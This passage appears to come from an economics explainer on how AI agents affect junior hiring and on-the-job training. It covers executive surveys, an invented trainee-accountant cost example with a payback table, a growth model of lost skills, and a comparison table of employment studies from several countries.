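Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that they expected AI to reduce total employment slightly in the near term. Larger companies were more inclined to cut routine clerical posts, and smaller ones to add technical posts. The slight overall decline therefore understates the risk to people seeking entry-level accounts jobs at large companies.

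Executives' explanations for job cuts are less reliable than their headcounts. Brookings, a US research institute, points out that companies are under pressure to show investors and others that they are using AI. Blaming AI for layoffs makes a chief executive sound forward-looking, which is better than seeming careless for having hired too many people after the pandemic. SIEPR adds that some firms cut staff to free up cash for AI investment. AI leads to job losses in these cases even though it hasn't taken over any of the work.

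Executives may also fail to notice an effect. When a team leader does not replace a departing junior because an agent handles the invoices, nobody has to announce a job cut or record a reason. According to SIEPR, human resources managers told researchers that AI's influence was clearer in posts that firms merged or never filled. Surveys of headcount changes could easily miss this, because a firm that would have grown by five people but stayed the same size has no change to report.

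### Why firms pay for juniors at all

Firms employ juniors both for the routine work they do and because they will need seniors later, and much of what a senior knows comes from years of doing junior work. Most of these studies consider only the routine work. If that were the only reason to employ juniors, a firm should stop hiring them as soon as an agent could do the same work for less.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, describe training as an exchange. Novices want an expert's knowledge but can't afford to buy it, so they work for low wages in return. AI threatens this exchange by making their labour less valuable, but it may also make a fully trained expert more productive, which would increase the value of training.

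An invented example shows how these forces work against each other. A trainee accountant costs a firm $55,000 a year in pay and $15,000 in supervision, and does routine work worth $60,000. After two years the trainee is qualified and brings in somewhat more than the firm pays them. The firm can keep part of this gain if changing jobs is inconvenient or if some of the accountant's skills are useful only at that firm. Then an agent becomes able to do the routine work for $10,000, so having a trainee do it is worth no more than that to the firm.

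| | Before the agent | With the agent | With the agent and more productive seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a trainee's work per year | $60,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Pay and supervision per year | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Firm's loss over two years of training | $20,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Firm's gain per year after training | $15,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Years after training to recover the loss | 1.3 | 8 | 3 |

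Before the agent arrived, training paid for itself if the accountant stayed for 16 months after qualifying. With the agent, the accountant would have to stay for eight years, and few employers would count on that. Cutting the trainee's pay can't solve the problem, because the trainee would have to pay the firm $5,000 a year for it to break even during training. If the agent also makes qualified accountants much more productive, as in the last column, three years would be enough and the firm might go on hiring.

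Rival firms make this harder, because a competitor that spent nothing on training can afford to offer the newly qualified accountant a raise. Each firm would like the others to do the training. This was tolerable when trainees nearly covered their costs, since a firm that lost one lost only $20,000. When the loss is $120,000, more firms will try to recruit accountants trained elsewhere, and if they all do, the supply of qualified accountants will eventually run short. Higher pay for the remaining seniors might then persuade some firms to start training again, but new trainees would take years to qualify.

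*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating entry-level tasks affects the whole economy. In the model, output rises immediately because seniors can do more by themselves, but later generations learn less, which slows growth. Ide roughly estimates that this could lower annual growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points in the long run. AI assistants could offset part of the loss by helping people who never acquired the skills, though they might also give juniors less reason to acquire them.

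Junior hiring is an unreliable guide to how good agents are. Firms that need future seniors may keep hiring trainees after agents can do their work equally well, and firms that expect agents to improve may stop hiring trainees sooner. A firm that keeps its trainees will probably also change what they do. They might spend less time matching invoices and more time checking the agent's matches, although it isn't clear that they would learn as much from checking.

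### The studies side by side

| Study | Country | Data | Comparison | Result for young or junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | United States | LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, 281,111 firms | Firms that recruit AI integrators with other firms | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
| Kharazian and colleagues | United States | AI spending and workforce records, 21,559 firms | Employment before and after firms adopt AI | Entry-level headcount up 12% at the heaviest spenders |
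| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | Survey of 25,000 workers linked to official records | Workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't | No difference in early-career share |
| Klein Teeselink | United Kingdom | Firms' workforces and vacancies | Highly exposed firms with less exposed ones | Junior posts down 5.8% |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | United States | Monthly household survey | Entry into exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT | Down about 14%, barely significant |
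| Banque de France | France | Permanent hiring | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones | Larger fall in exposed occupations |
| Statistics Canada | Canada | Youth hiring | More exposed jobs with less exposed ones | Hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU and United States | More than 12,000 firms | European firms, using American peers' adoption rates | None given separately; no fall in total employment |
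| Yotzov and colleagues | United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Australia | Survey of nearly 6,000 executives | Executives' own estimates of AI's effect | None given separately; nine in ten report no effect on employment |
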